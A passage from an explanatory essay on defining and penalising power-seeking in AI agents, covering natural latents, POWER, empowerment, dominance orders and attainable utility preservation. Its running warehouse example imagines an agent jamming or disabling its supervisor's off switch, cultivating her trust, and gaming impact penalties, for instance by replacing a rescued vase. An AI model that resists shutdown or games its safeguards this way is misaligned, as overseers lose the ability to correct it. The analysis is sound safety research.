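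This does avoid the crisis, but the definition may stop matching what its designers had in mind. Suppose the warehouse agent can only believe in worlds that its 200 numbers can describe, and the seventeenth still stands for the switch on the wall. The supervisor installs a second, wireless switch. The agent has no number for the new switch, so when she uses it, the agent attributes the stoppage to a battery fault, which it does have a number for. Jamming the radio signal turns out to prevent the "fault". If jamming takes a day and removes all risk of a stoppage, it is worth 900 parcels, compared with 526 for ordinary work. The penalty on the seventeenth number still applies but has no effect on this plan.

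A richer prior wouldn't necessarily help. An agent that can believe only in Newtonian particles might explain quantum phenomena by supposing that the particles form a giant computer that simulates a quantum world and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. A penalty on acquiring matter would then apply to the particles of the imaginary computer.

A milder version lets the agent build any models but requires it to evaluate outcomes only in its original concepts. The agent then needs a rule, φ, to translate the states of its best model back into those concepts.

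### Concepts that any good model shares

Some concepts may appear in every good model of the same world, so a definition in terms of them would survive a change of model. Temperature seems to be one, since physicists kept using it after they adopted quantum mechanics. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions a concept must carry over from one model to another.

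They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities to what they will observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between the two parts with latent variables, quantities that the agent does not observe directly. Alice's latents may be quite different from Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions that a latent can satisfy:

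- Mediation: given the value of the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one says nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion provides almost no further information about the motion in the other.

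If Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but Alice can still calculate the same number from either of them. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

The translation theorem adds a converse. Suppose Alice's latent satisfies mediation. Every mediating latent Bob might use will determine hers if and only if hers is natural. Bob could, for instance, use the whole of X₁, which satisfies mediation trivially. For his latent to determine Alice's, hers must then be a function of X₁, and by the same argument also of X₂.

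Real cases usually meet the theorem's two conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for errors in both. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second result nearly always predicts the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can predict Carol's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

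This would help with the temperature goal. If designers state it as what separate portions of the gas have in common, without mentioning atoms, a quantum model that explains the same connection must still contain the temperature in some form. It also helps explain the corridor. One sensor reading is enough to identify the right end, but no single reading distinguishes old cell 2 from old cell 3, so a prohibition on cell 2 depends on a concept that fails the redundancy condition.

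The warehouse switch might pass. If a camera on the switch and a log in the control room each show whether it works, "the switch works" satisfies redundancy. Suppose the agent later combines keys and switches into a single network. If the new model fully explains why the footage and the log agree, some function of that network must still give the state of the switch. The designers could attach the whole penalty to this function.

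### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not what it is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Finding the right function inside a trained system is a separate research problem, usually called eliciting latent knowledge. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only when some quantity can be calculated from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given its value.

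A more serious limit is the assumption that both models make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which the predictions differ only slightly. One agent is almost certain that a communication channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, while the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions diverge by only about 50 bits, because that much evidence would move one agent to the other's view. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and the second agent's is empty.

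An agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts something better, so exact agreement between the two is a demanding requirement. But they need to agree only about the observables in question, and a classical and a quantum model of a warm room can agree very closely. The post's readers also doubt that the counterexample is typical, since its two agents believe in very different worlds. An addition to the post shows that one way of constructing latents gives similar latents when the predictions are similar, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables increases.

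Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has the same aim as natural latents. According to *Condensation and relevance*, agents that agree on some objective observables should, under further assumptions, also share a set of abstract concepts. Condensation allows more structure than natural latents because each group of observables can have its own latent. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* gives the example of points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. A good model has one latent for the centre of each cluster and another for the centre of each larger group. The post shows that agreement between natural latents is a special case of agreement between condensations.

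Access to a warehouse has a similar structure, with keys for single doors, keys for whole floors and a master key for the site, so condensation may suit power better than a single latent would. But *Research directions in condensation* lists as open problems finding more natural examples and weaker conditions that still make the latents approximately unique. It also describes cases, such as a random walk, where the variables in two reasonable models don't match one to one, but a few variables in one model determine each variable in the other. If the agent switched between such models, a penalty on one variable would have to become a penalty on some combination of several.

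### Does power qualify?

All these results concern what agents observe. Power also depends on what would happen if an agent did something that it may never do.

Suppose the warehouse agent has a door code that it has never tried. In one model the code opens the server room, from which the agent could disable the switch in a day. In another model the code does nothing. As long as the agent leaves the door alone, both models predict the same observations. But its best plan is worth 900 parcels in the first model and 526 in the second, so any measure based on what the agent could attain will differ between them. The code's effect also fails redundancy, since nothing the agent has observed reveals it.

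Some concepts of power are still likely to carry over to a new model because they can be learned from more than one set of records. The agent's budget appears in both the bank statement and the warehouse accounts. If people use every key often, last month's door log and this month's will each show which keys open which doors. But no log records the powers that worry designers most, such as disabling the supervisor's switch for good, because nobody has used them. In the discussion under the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents*, a reader makes a similar point about human values, saying that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining.

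A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects an AI's concepts to match people's to some extent in the "purely predictive aspects of the natural world". Power is not purely predictive. A reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests comparing two models by whether they agree about the effects of interventions (deliberate changes to the world) as well as about passive observations. This standard would suit power better, because the two models of the door code would no longer count as equivalent.

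Designers would then need evidence about interventions. They could get some by letting the agent try every key and code in a replica of the warehouse that controls nothing real. This test would settle the question of the server room, but not how much the supervisor would let the agent do after it had spent a year winning her trust.

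## Can power be measured as what an agent could attain, whatever its goal?

The supervisor's trust would be hard to put on a list of resources, but winning it changes what the warehouse agent can do next. Money, keys and a disabled switch also matter to the agent because of what they let it do. Designers could therefore measure the ability these things provide instead of listing them. The agent would work out how well it could do from a given situation in its world-model, and treat any increase in that value as a gain in power.

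How well an agent could do depends on its goal. A second forklift raises the agent's attainable utility for delivering parcels but not for proving theorems. To measure power in general, designers can average attainable utility over many goals, count the different effects the agent could have regardless of goal, or require an improvement for every goal.

### Averaging over many goals

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, the optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can obtain starting from state s, so it measures how well the agent could do at one goal. They first propose measuring power as the average of V*(s) over a distribution of reward functions, each representing a different goal.

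Suppose the warehouse agent is in a corridor and can step into either the loading bay or the office, and will then stay there. Each of the three places has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The better of two such draws is 2/3 on average. At γ = 0.9, the later steps have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The corridor's average optimal value is therefore 0.5 for the current step plus 9 × 2/3 = 6 for the later steps, or 6.5.

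Turner and colleagues make two corrections to this figure. The 0.5 is a reward for being where the agent already is, which nothing it does can change, so they subtract it. The remaining 6 reflects the discount rate as well as the agent's options. At γ = 0.99 it would be 66, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. They therefore divide by the total weight of the later steps, γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 in the first case and 99 in the second. The result is 2/3 in both cases, and they call it POWER:

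POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of the current state, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions.

The same calculation works for any number k of final outcomes that the agent can reach in one step. The chance that k independent draws all fall below x is xᵏ, so the best draw averages k/(k + 1). An agent that is switched off for good has one outcome and scores 1/2. An agent with two outcomes scores 2/3, and one with three scores 3/4. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or move back and forth between two states, but it can't stay in the second. It scores only about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because it can collect the second state's reward at most every other step.

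Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER doesn't distinguish control from luck. A state that brings high reward whatever the agent does has high POWER. This can't happen when every state's reward has the same distribution, as in the corridor, because every state then has the same average reward. It can happen with other distributions. Turner and colleagues themselves point out that if the only goal in the distribution is to be in a dead-end state, that state has the highest POWER.

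### Options the agent doesn't know how to use

The optimal value assumes that the agent follows the best policy, even if the agent could not find that policy. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy has a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say the person has the power to win the lottery.

The same thing happens with a door that opens to a six-digit code. Some sequence of key presses opens it, so if the model contains the right code, POWER is calculated as if the agent could already get in. Learning the code then adds nothing to the agent's POWER, even though the code may be the only thing it lacks.

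Turner and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the best policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions and five possible final outcomes. Three outcomes are easy to find, but each of the other two can be reached by only one action. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it has found the three easy outcomes and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

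The variant counts cognitive enhancement, which is on Bostrom's list, as a gain in power. But it also requires knowing which policy the agent would come up with for each goal, including goals it has never had. Designers would have to learn this from the agent's planning software or from experiments on the agent.

### What "most goals" means in the theorems

The distribution of goals can determine which of two states has more POWER, so Turner and colleagues look for rankings that hold for most distributions. They define "most" using orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting its rewards among the states. A ranking holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as disagree. "Most" is defined the same way for distributions.

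Suppose the warehouse agent can end up switched off, in day service or in night service, and that the rewards for these outcomes are 9, 5 and 1 in some order. Being switched off gets the 9 in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is optimal in the other four. The choice of numbers doesn't matter, because whenever being switched off is best, swapping its reward with that of day service gives another goal in the same orbit for which staying on is best.

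Their theorems apply this exchange to whole sets of futures:

- If the futures worth choosing from one state can be relabelled so that they form part of the futures available from another, the second state has at least as much POWER for most distributions. This holds at every discount rate.
- Under similar conditions, an action that keeps more options open leads to more POWER for most distributions, and it is also optimal for most goals.
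- An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future tends to end up in the larger of two similar sets of lasting outcomes. Shutdown is a single lasting outcome, so most goals favour avoiding it if the agent could remain in several other states instead.

They illustrate the last result with the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state. Most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

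The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner later extended the argument to satisficers, which pick at random among plans that are good enough, and to other agents that choose plans based only on their expected utility. Even for optimal agents, an option with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one counterexample, an option with a POWER of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while an option with a POWER of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful route is a detour for most goals.

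The main limit for a definition is that "most" guarantees little. It requires only that, in each orbit, at least half of the distributions that don't give a tie produce the stated ranking. Designers still have to pick one distribution, and it may produce the opposite ranking.

### Goals that people would actually give an agent

The exchange argument assumes that the class of goals is closed under permutation, so if designers might specify one goal, they might also specify any reshuffling of it. Turner later called this unrealistic. People reward a system for features they can observe, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. Most reshufflings of such a reward would score one state highly and a nearly identical state badly, with no simple rule behind the difference.

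Restricting goals to features can strengthen the tendency or remove it. In one of his small grid worlds, going left can lead to two resting places and going right can lead to three, so at least half of the permuted goals favour going right. The only shape the agent can reach on the left is a triangle, while on the right it can reach a circle and a star. If a goal can depend only on the shape the agent is standing on, at least two-thirds of the permutations favour going right.

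In another grid, the features are the agent's coordinates. Going left ends at (−1, −1) and going right ends at (1, 1). An agent with negative weights on both coordinates goes left, and still goes left if the two weights are swapped. The theorems do not apply here, because no relabelling of the features turns the left side into part of the right.

In the warehouse, goals are of this second kind if people score the agent only by penalties for electricity used and parcels damaged. A switched-off agent uses no electricity and damages nothing, so being switched off gets the top score under every such goal. POWER, averaged over these goals, is therefore highest when the agent is switched off, and the agent would break a rule against gaining POWER by shutting itself down.

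Turner also came to reject the idea that a reward function specifies the goal of a system trained on it. This weakens the theorems as forecasts of what trained systems will do. It matters less for POWER as a measure, because the reward functions are used only to score what the agent could attain, and the agent need not have any of them as its goal. However, designers who choose realistic reward functions have to find features such as "parcels damaged" in the agent's ontology before they can calculate POWER.

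### Counting effects instead of goals

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005 that doesn't use goals at all. Empowerment is the maximum information an agent's actions can carry to its later observations. It borrows the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication, where it means the most information a noisy line can carry reliably. The agent's choice of actions is the message, its sensors at a later time are the receiver, and the world in between is the line. For a sequence of n actions A and the sensor reading S at the end of it,

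empowerment = max I(A; S)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the reading. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions at random. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains, this is a device for scoring a state and does not predict what anyone in that state will do.

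Researchers originally intended empowerment as a quantity for agents to increase. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) builds on the idea that organisms act to maintain or improve their empowerment. A safeguard would instead limit the same quantity.

Empowerment has a natural zero, which POWER lacks. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same next state, as it does for an agent that is permanently switched off. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about.

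Suppose the warehouse has three doors, all shut, and each hour the agent can open or shut one of them or do nothing. In one hour it can reach any of four patterns of open and shut doors, which is 2 bits. In two hours it can reach seven, or about 2.8 bits, and in three hours all eight, or 3 bits.

These figures assume a camera that shows every door. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by including a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count. If the camera shows only one door, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit, however many doors it controls. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so its ability to push the box doesn't count toward its empowerment. An agent that had to keep its empowerment low could therefore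 cover the camera instead of giving up its keys.

Designers also have to decide what counts as an action. If they count only the movements of the agent's wheels, its ability to hire a contractor by email adds nothing to its measured power.

The horizon n is just as important, because it can determine whether disabling an off switch increases the agent's empowerment. Suppose a supervisor has a 10 per cent chance of switching the agent off each evening, and staff shut all the doors when she does. Over three hours in the afternoon, the agent has 3 bits of empowerment whether or not the switch works, so it gains nothing by disabling it. Over ten evenings with the switch intact, the probability that the agent is still running falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A line that loses the whole message 65 per cent of the time has 35 per cent of its original capacity, so the agent has about 1 bit with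 the switch intact, compared with 3 bits if it disables the switch.

Turner and colleagues criticise this arbitrary horizon because it has no connection with the agent's discount rate. In one of their examples, the score depends on whether the horizon n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows. In another, two states have the same empowerment although one of them lets the agent control an intermediate result as well as the final one, because only the final result counts. They suggest that counting whole trajectories might help, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a version of this in which the person also observes each state before acting again. Over T steps with |A| possible actions at each, the result is at most T log₂|A| bits, and designers still have to choose T.

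*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents that act through text. It models the agent as acting in a Markov decision process, with a policy that depends on the language model and on a prompt that may include instructions, memories and earlier reasoning. Its main measure, effective empowerment, is mutual information averaged over the states the agent encounters under that policy, estimated from text records of what the agent did. If rewards are distributed uniformly, higher empowerment means higher expected reward, so the paper uses empowerment as a proxy for general ability.

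Effective empowerment depends on what the agent does, whereas the 2005 definition takes the maximum over what it could do. Effective empowerment therefore does not count an administrator's password that the agent holds but never uses. That omission may be acceptable in a test of ability, but it is serious in a measure of power.

### A ranking without a distribution over goals

POWER and empowerment each reduce a situation to one number. Oberman separates the comparisons that need such a number from those that don't. He describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The feasible set F(x) contains the occupancy measures of all the policies the agent could follow from situation x. In the dominance order, x is at least as powerful as another situation x′ if F(x) contains F(x′).

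Equivalently, x dominates x′ exactly when the agent can do at least as well from x as from x′ for every utility function. This requires no assumptions about which goals are likely, because a single goal that favours x′ is enough to prevent x from dominating it.

The drawback is that the dominance order leaves many pairs unranked. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel, since each may be able to do things the other can't. A single score ranks such pairs by using an additional input, which is a distribution over goals for POWER and a way of weighting the agent's possible effects for empowerment. Oberman points out that all scores consistent with the dominance order agree on the pairs it ranks and can disagree only on the others. He also criticises empowerment because it has no connection with anyone's goals, so a loss of 2 bits doesn't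 show what a person can no longer achieve.

Taken literally, the dominance order ranks no two different states of the same model. If a goal rewards only being in x′, an agent already in x′ does better than an agent in x, which has to get there first, so x cannot dominate x′. By the same argument, x′ cannot dominate x. Designers can get a useful order by leaving out the current state, as POWER does, or by letting goals depend on only part of the situation, as Oberman does when he compares people in the same circumstances who rely on an adviser to different degrees.

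If goals concern only what happens from now on, a larger budget dominates a smaller one, provided the agent can leave the extra money untouched and no goal refers to the balance itself. A disabled switch also seems to dominate a working one, because the agent could use a random number to stop itself with 10 per cent probability each evening and so reproduce everything that would have happened with the switch intact.

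### Why there is no complete ranking

Tarsney reaches a parallel conclusion using decision trees. In his account, an agent's power depends on which lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it could bring about. He defines four relations in which one situation gives more power than another. In the simplest, the first situation offers all the lotteries of the second and some others, and an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. A stronger relation requires the larger set of lotteries to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, and then the agent is almost certain to choose it. The other two are like these but allow the outcomes to be relabelled first.

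Several items from the usual lists fit these relations with some idealisation. An agent that survives can normally do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival adds lotteries without removing any. Free information does the same, because the agent can ignore it.

Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of situations works for every reasonable distribution of goals. For example, four firms might be bidding to maintain the warehouse. With a veto, the agent can rule out one firm, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance of winning. With a vote, it can raise one firm's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

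| Agent's utilities for the four firms | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one firm, 1 for each of the others | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one firm, 0 for each of the others | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers the veto if it is easy to please and the vote if it is hard to please. If each firm's utility is instead an independent draw between 0 and 1, both powers have an average value of exactly 0.6. A slightly different distribution could make either one more valuable. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles alone will either leave some pairs of situations unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

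Absolute power is an exception, since an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can attain every lottery over outcomes. Designers might therefore use dominance to prohibit the most extreme situations without restricting ordinary trade-offs, but an agent can approach those situations through steps that each give something up. For example, the warehouse agent loses a day's work by disabling the switch, so if goals can refer to today's deliveries, dominance doesn't rank disabling it above continuing to work.

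### When one outcome becomes three

A small example, not taken from these works, shows how an ontology shift affects the measures. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one final outcome, in which the agent is parked and switched off. The right door leads to a choice between day service and night service. The agent then adopts a finer model, which also records which of three bays it is parked in. In each model, the rewards of all outcomes are drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

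| | POWER, left door | POWER, right door | Empowerment, left door | Empowerment, right door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| New model, agent chooses the bay | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| New model, chance chooses the bay | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If the agent can choose its bay in the same warehouse, the ranking reverses, and an agent about to be switched off for good has more POWER than one that will go on working. The count of goals reverses too. Going right was optimal for two-thirds of the permutations of any three different rewards, but is now optimal for only two-fifths of the permutations of any five.

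If chance picks the bay, the left door offers a single lottery over three rewards. Their average is still 1/2, so the ranking does not change. The effect of extra detail therefore depends on whether the agent controls it.

An even split would also have preserved the ranking. If day service and night service had each become three outcomes as well, the right door would have scored 6/7 against 3/4. But agents add detail where it improves their predictions, so they have no reason to refine their models evenly.

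Designers could prevent the reversal by giving all three bays the reward that "switched off" had under each old goal. The left door would then score 1/2 again. The agent would have to know that the three new outcomes are the old one divided up, which is the kind of correspondence de Blanc's map φ was meant to find. Empowerment could be fixed similarly, with a sensor that does not distinguish between the bays, but this requires the same knowledge. Dominance gives no ranking in either model, because some goals favour being switched off and others favour staying in service.

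### Dominance in coarse and fine models

When dominance does rank two situations, the ranking survives a change to a coarser model. Suppose each fine outcome belongs to exactly one coarse outcome, and the coarse model contains exactly the same futures as the fine one, described in less detail. If the agent can bring about every fine future from x that it could from x′, the same is true of the coarse futures. In symbols, if q translates fine futures into coarse ones, then F(x) ⊇ F(x′) implies q(F(x)) ⊇ q(F(x′)). This is true even if q is probabilistic, as with the 0.503 in de Blanc's corridor, as long as the same probabilities apply to both situations.

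The guarantee doesn't hold when an agent moves from a coarse model to a finer one, as it usually does when learning. The finer model can express goals that the coarse one could not, and any of these may favour the situation that used to be dominated.

For example, the disabled switch dominated the working switch because the agent could stop itself with a probability of 10 per cent each evening. That argument treats "off" as a single outcome. A finer model might distinguish "the supervisor switched it off" from "the agent switched itself off". Disabling the switch makes the first outcome impossible, so a goal that rewards only being switched off by the supervisor does better with the switch intact, and neither switch dominates the other. A rule that prohibited only dominant gains in power would therefore prohibit disabling the switch in the crude model but allow it in the more accurate one.

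### What no longer needs a name

Measures of ability solve one problem with de Blanc's translation, which gave the warehouse agent the same penalty with or without the code for the building's security system. Suppose the code adds a third final outcome to the two the agent could already bring about. If the agent recalculates its POWER in the new model, it gets 2/3 without the code and 3/4 with it. Empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58, and having the code dominates not having it because the agent doesn't have to use it. None of these measures requires anyone to anticipate the code or find the number that stands for it.

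The measures would capture the supervisor's trust in the same way, provided the agent's model predicts how she will behave. They are only as good as the model's predictions about actions nobody has tried. They also require a boundary between the agent's own actions and everything else, which is harder to draw for an agent that appears as an object in its own model.

They are also hard to compute, since POWER requires an optimal policy for every goal in the distribution. *Efficient Empowerment* says the standard algorithm for empowerment needs too much computation for a robot to run as it works, and proposes a faster method. Designers would have to estimate POWER from a sample of goals, which could easily miss the few goals for which a particular key matters.

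Designers also cannot fix a limit on POWER in advance, such as 0.7. An agent with two final outcomes has a POWER of 2/3, which is below this limit. If a new model divides each outcome into three that the agent can choose among, its POWER rises to 6/7, even though the agent has gained nothing. Designers would have to compare two situations within the same model, such as the agent's position before and after an action.

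The size of the difference still depends on how detailed that model is. Doubling the final outcomes from two to four raises POWER by 0.13, but doubling them from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by only 0.0005. Empowerment rises by 1 bit in both cases. A penalty proportional to POWER could therefore deter an agent while its model is crude but become negligible as the model becomes more detailed.

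## What happens when an agent is penalised for changing what it could attain?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares what an agent could attain in two situations within the same model. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed it to deal with badly specified rewards. Designers can correct a factory robot's reward function once they see it misbehave, but the correction comes too late if the robot has already broken the machinery. They would like the robot to keep its ability to pursue the correct goal, but nobody has managed to specify that goal. AUP instead penalises the robot for losing its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals, because a broken machine gets in the way of most goals that involve the factory. The penalty also applies when the agent's abilities grow, so it could be used to exclude power-seeking.

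### The penalty

Designers give the agent a task reward R and a set of n auxiliary goals, R₁ to Rₙ, which it does not pursue. For each auxiliary goal, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the value it could attain by taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible for that goal. It also estimates Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. A simple form of the penalised reward, which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, is

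R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The weight λ controls how much a change in ability costs compared with the task reward. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

Suppose the warehouse agent can earn a task reward of 1 by collecting a master key and fetching an urgent parcel. Its only auxiliary goal is to tidy the offices, and the key would raise what it could attain for that goal from 6 to 9. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 1.5. The total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing, so the agent leaves the key alone.

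The 2019 version also divides the penalty by the agent's total attainable utility when it does nothing, so doubling every auxiliary reward does not change the penalty. The penalty for the key is then only 0.5 × 3/6 = 0.25, and the agent takes the key. Designers would need a λ above 2 to prevent this.

Dividing also reduces the penalty for gradual gains. If the agent's attainable utility rises from 6 to 60 in one step, the increase is 9 times the starting value. If it rises in many small steps, and the agent divides each increase by the value it has already reached, the ratios add up to about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

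Turner suggests that designers start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if the penalty for a catastrophic plan is much larger than the penalty for any plan they want the agent to carry out.

### Measuring ability instead of changes in the world

Turner argues that an event has an impact on us when it changes our ability to get what we want. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously, but it would not matter to us. A $20,000 bonus feels equally important whether or not we know what matter is made of. Turner therefore thinks that other proposals for limiting an agent's impact measure the wrong thing, because they measure how much the world has changed, for instance by tracking chosen features of it.

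There seems to be good reason to stop listing features, because the penalty applies to whatever lets the agent attain more. As with POWER, designers don't have to find the master key in the model.

Turner's argument still depends on an ontology. He says the ontology must be rich enough to represent what the agent cares about, which a model with only one state would not be. Auxiliary goals also have to be defined on something, such as features or states. Designers can avoid choosing features by giving each state a random reward, but then the penalty, like POWER, depends on how the model divides the world into states.

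One reader gave the example of people who believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. Their goal refers to something in their world-model, but it is unclear what would preserve their ability to achieve it. Turner accepted that the formalism was not yet good enough to use as an explicit objective.

The penalty also depends on the ontology more directly, through the agent's predictions. Suppose the agent can earn a reward of 1 by helping the supervisor with her weekly report, and that her increased trust would raise the value of its auxiliary goal from 6 to 9. If its model predicts this, the penalty is again 1.5 and the agent doesn't help. If its model doesn't represent trust or its effects, the agent predicts a value of 6 whether or not it helps. The penalty is then zero, so the agent helps and gains her trust.

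An agent with this gap in its model can't seek trust in order to use it later, which limits the danger. But it may gain trust by accident and discover afterwards how useful that trust is. Whether the penalty then applies depends on the agent's baseline.

### Choosing a baseline

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines. The simplest is the state of the world when the agent starts. In one example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi moves the world irreversibly away from its starting state, so an agent penalised relative to this baseline has a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

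The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Using it removes the agent's reason to interfere with the diner but creates another problem. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It can avoid this by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

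AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised only once for each action, so it has no reason to put the vase back. However, the stepwise baseline also includes every past gain. If the warehouse agent learns about the supervisor's trust after winning it, it can attain 9 whether it acts or not, so it is never penalised for the increase. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty would start as soon as the agent's model improved, but the agent would also have a reason to undo its useful work.

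Another difficulty is that the penalty shrinks if the agent could gain the same ability a little later. Suppose the warehouse agent has γ = 0.9, a 10 per cent chance of shutdown each evening, and an auxiliary goal worth 1 for each day it is running. If it disables the switch today, it can attain 10. If it does nothing today, it can still disable the switch tomorrow and attain 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, which is only 0.9 less. If it never disabled the switch, it would attain about 5.3, which is about 4.7 less. To cancel the 374 parcels that the agent gains by disabling the switch, λ would have to be about 415 parcels if the penalty compares disabling it today with waiting a day, but only about 79 if the penalty compares disabling it today with never disabling it.

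Turner and colleagues therefore have the agent use its model to predict what would happen if it took the action and then waited for several steps, and compare this with what would happen if it waited from the start. This works for the switch if the predicted wait is long enough to include the shutdown and the model is accurate over that whole period.

The penalty applies to increases in attainable utility as well as decreases, so that it covers an agent avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be shut down can attain very little if it does not act, so escaping would increase its attainable utility. A penalty on decreases alone would not penalise the escape.

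### Relative reachability

Before AUP, Krakovna and colleagues had proposed relative reachability, which measures the options an agent has removed. The reachability of a state y from a state x, written R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already there and falls as the shortest expected route gets longer. If s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state, the measure is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

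where |S| is the number of states. This is the average loss of reachability, and gains do not count. A simpler measure would ask only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. But once the agent has broken one vase it can't get back, so breaking a hundred would cost no more. Under relative reachability, each further broken vase makes more states unreachable and adds to the penalty.

Every state has the same weight, so the result depends on how the model divides the world. Suppose a model has four states, in which the warehouse robot is loading, unloading, sorting or parked. Selling its lifting arm would make loading and unloading unreachable, for a penalty of 2/4 = 0.5. Filling the parking area with pallets would make only "parked" unreachable, for a penalty of 0.25. A finer model divides "parked" into five bays, making eight states. The penalty for selling the arm is now 2/8 = 0.25,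 and the penalty for filling the parking area is 5/8 = 0.625. To minimise the penalty, the robot would block the parking area in the first model and sell its arm in the second.

Krakovna and colleagues show that AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state is a version of relative reachability, so AUP can have the same problem.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five grid worlds, where the agent could move in four directions or stay still. It earned a reward of 1 for its task, and each world had a possible side effect that did not affect this reward. The side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Each of the 30 auxiliary goals gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Most of the agents planned nine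 steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalty on decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, without a model for planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
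| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

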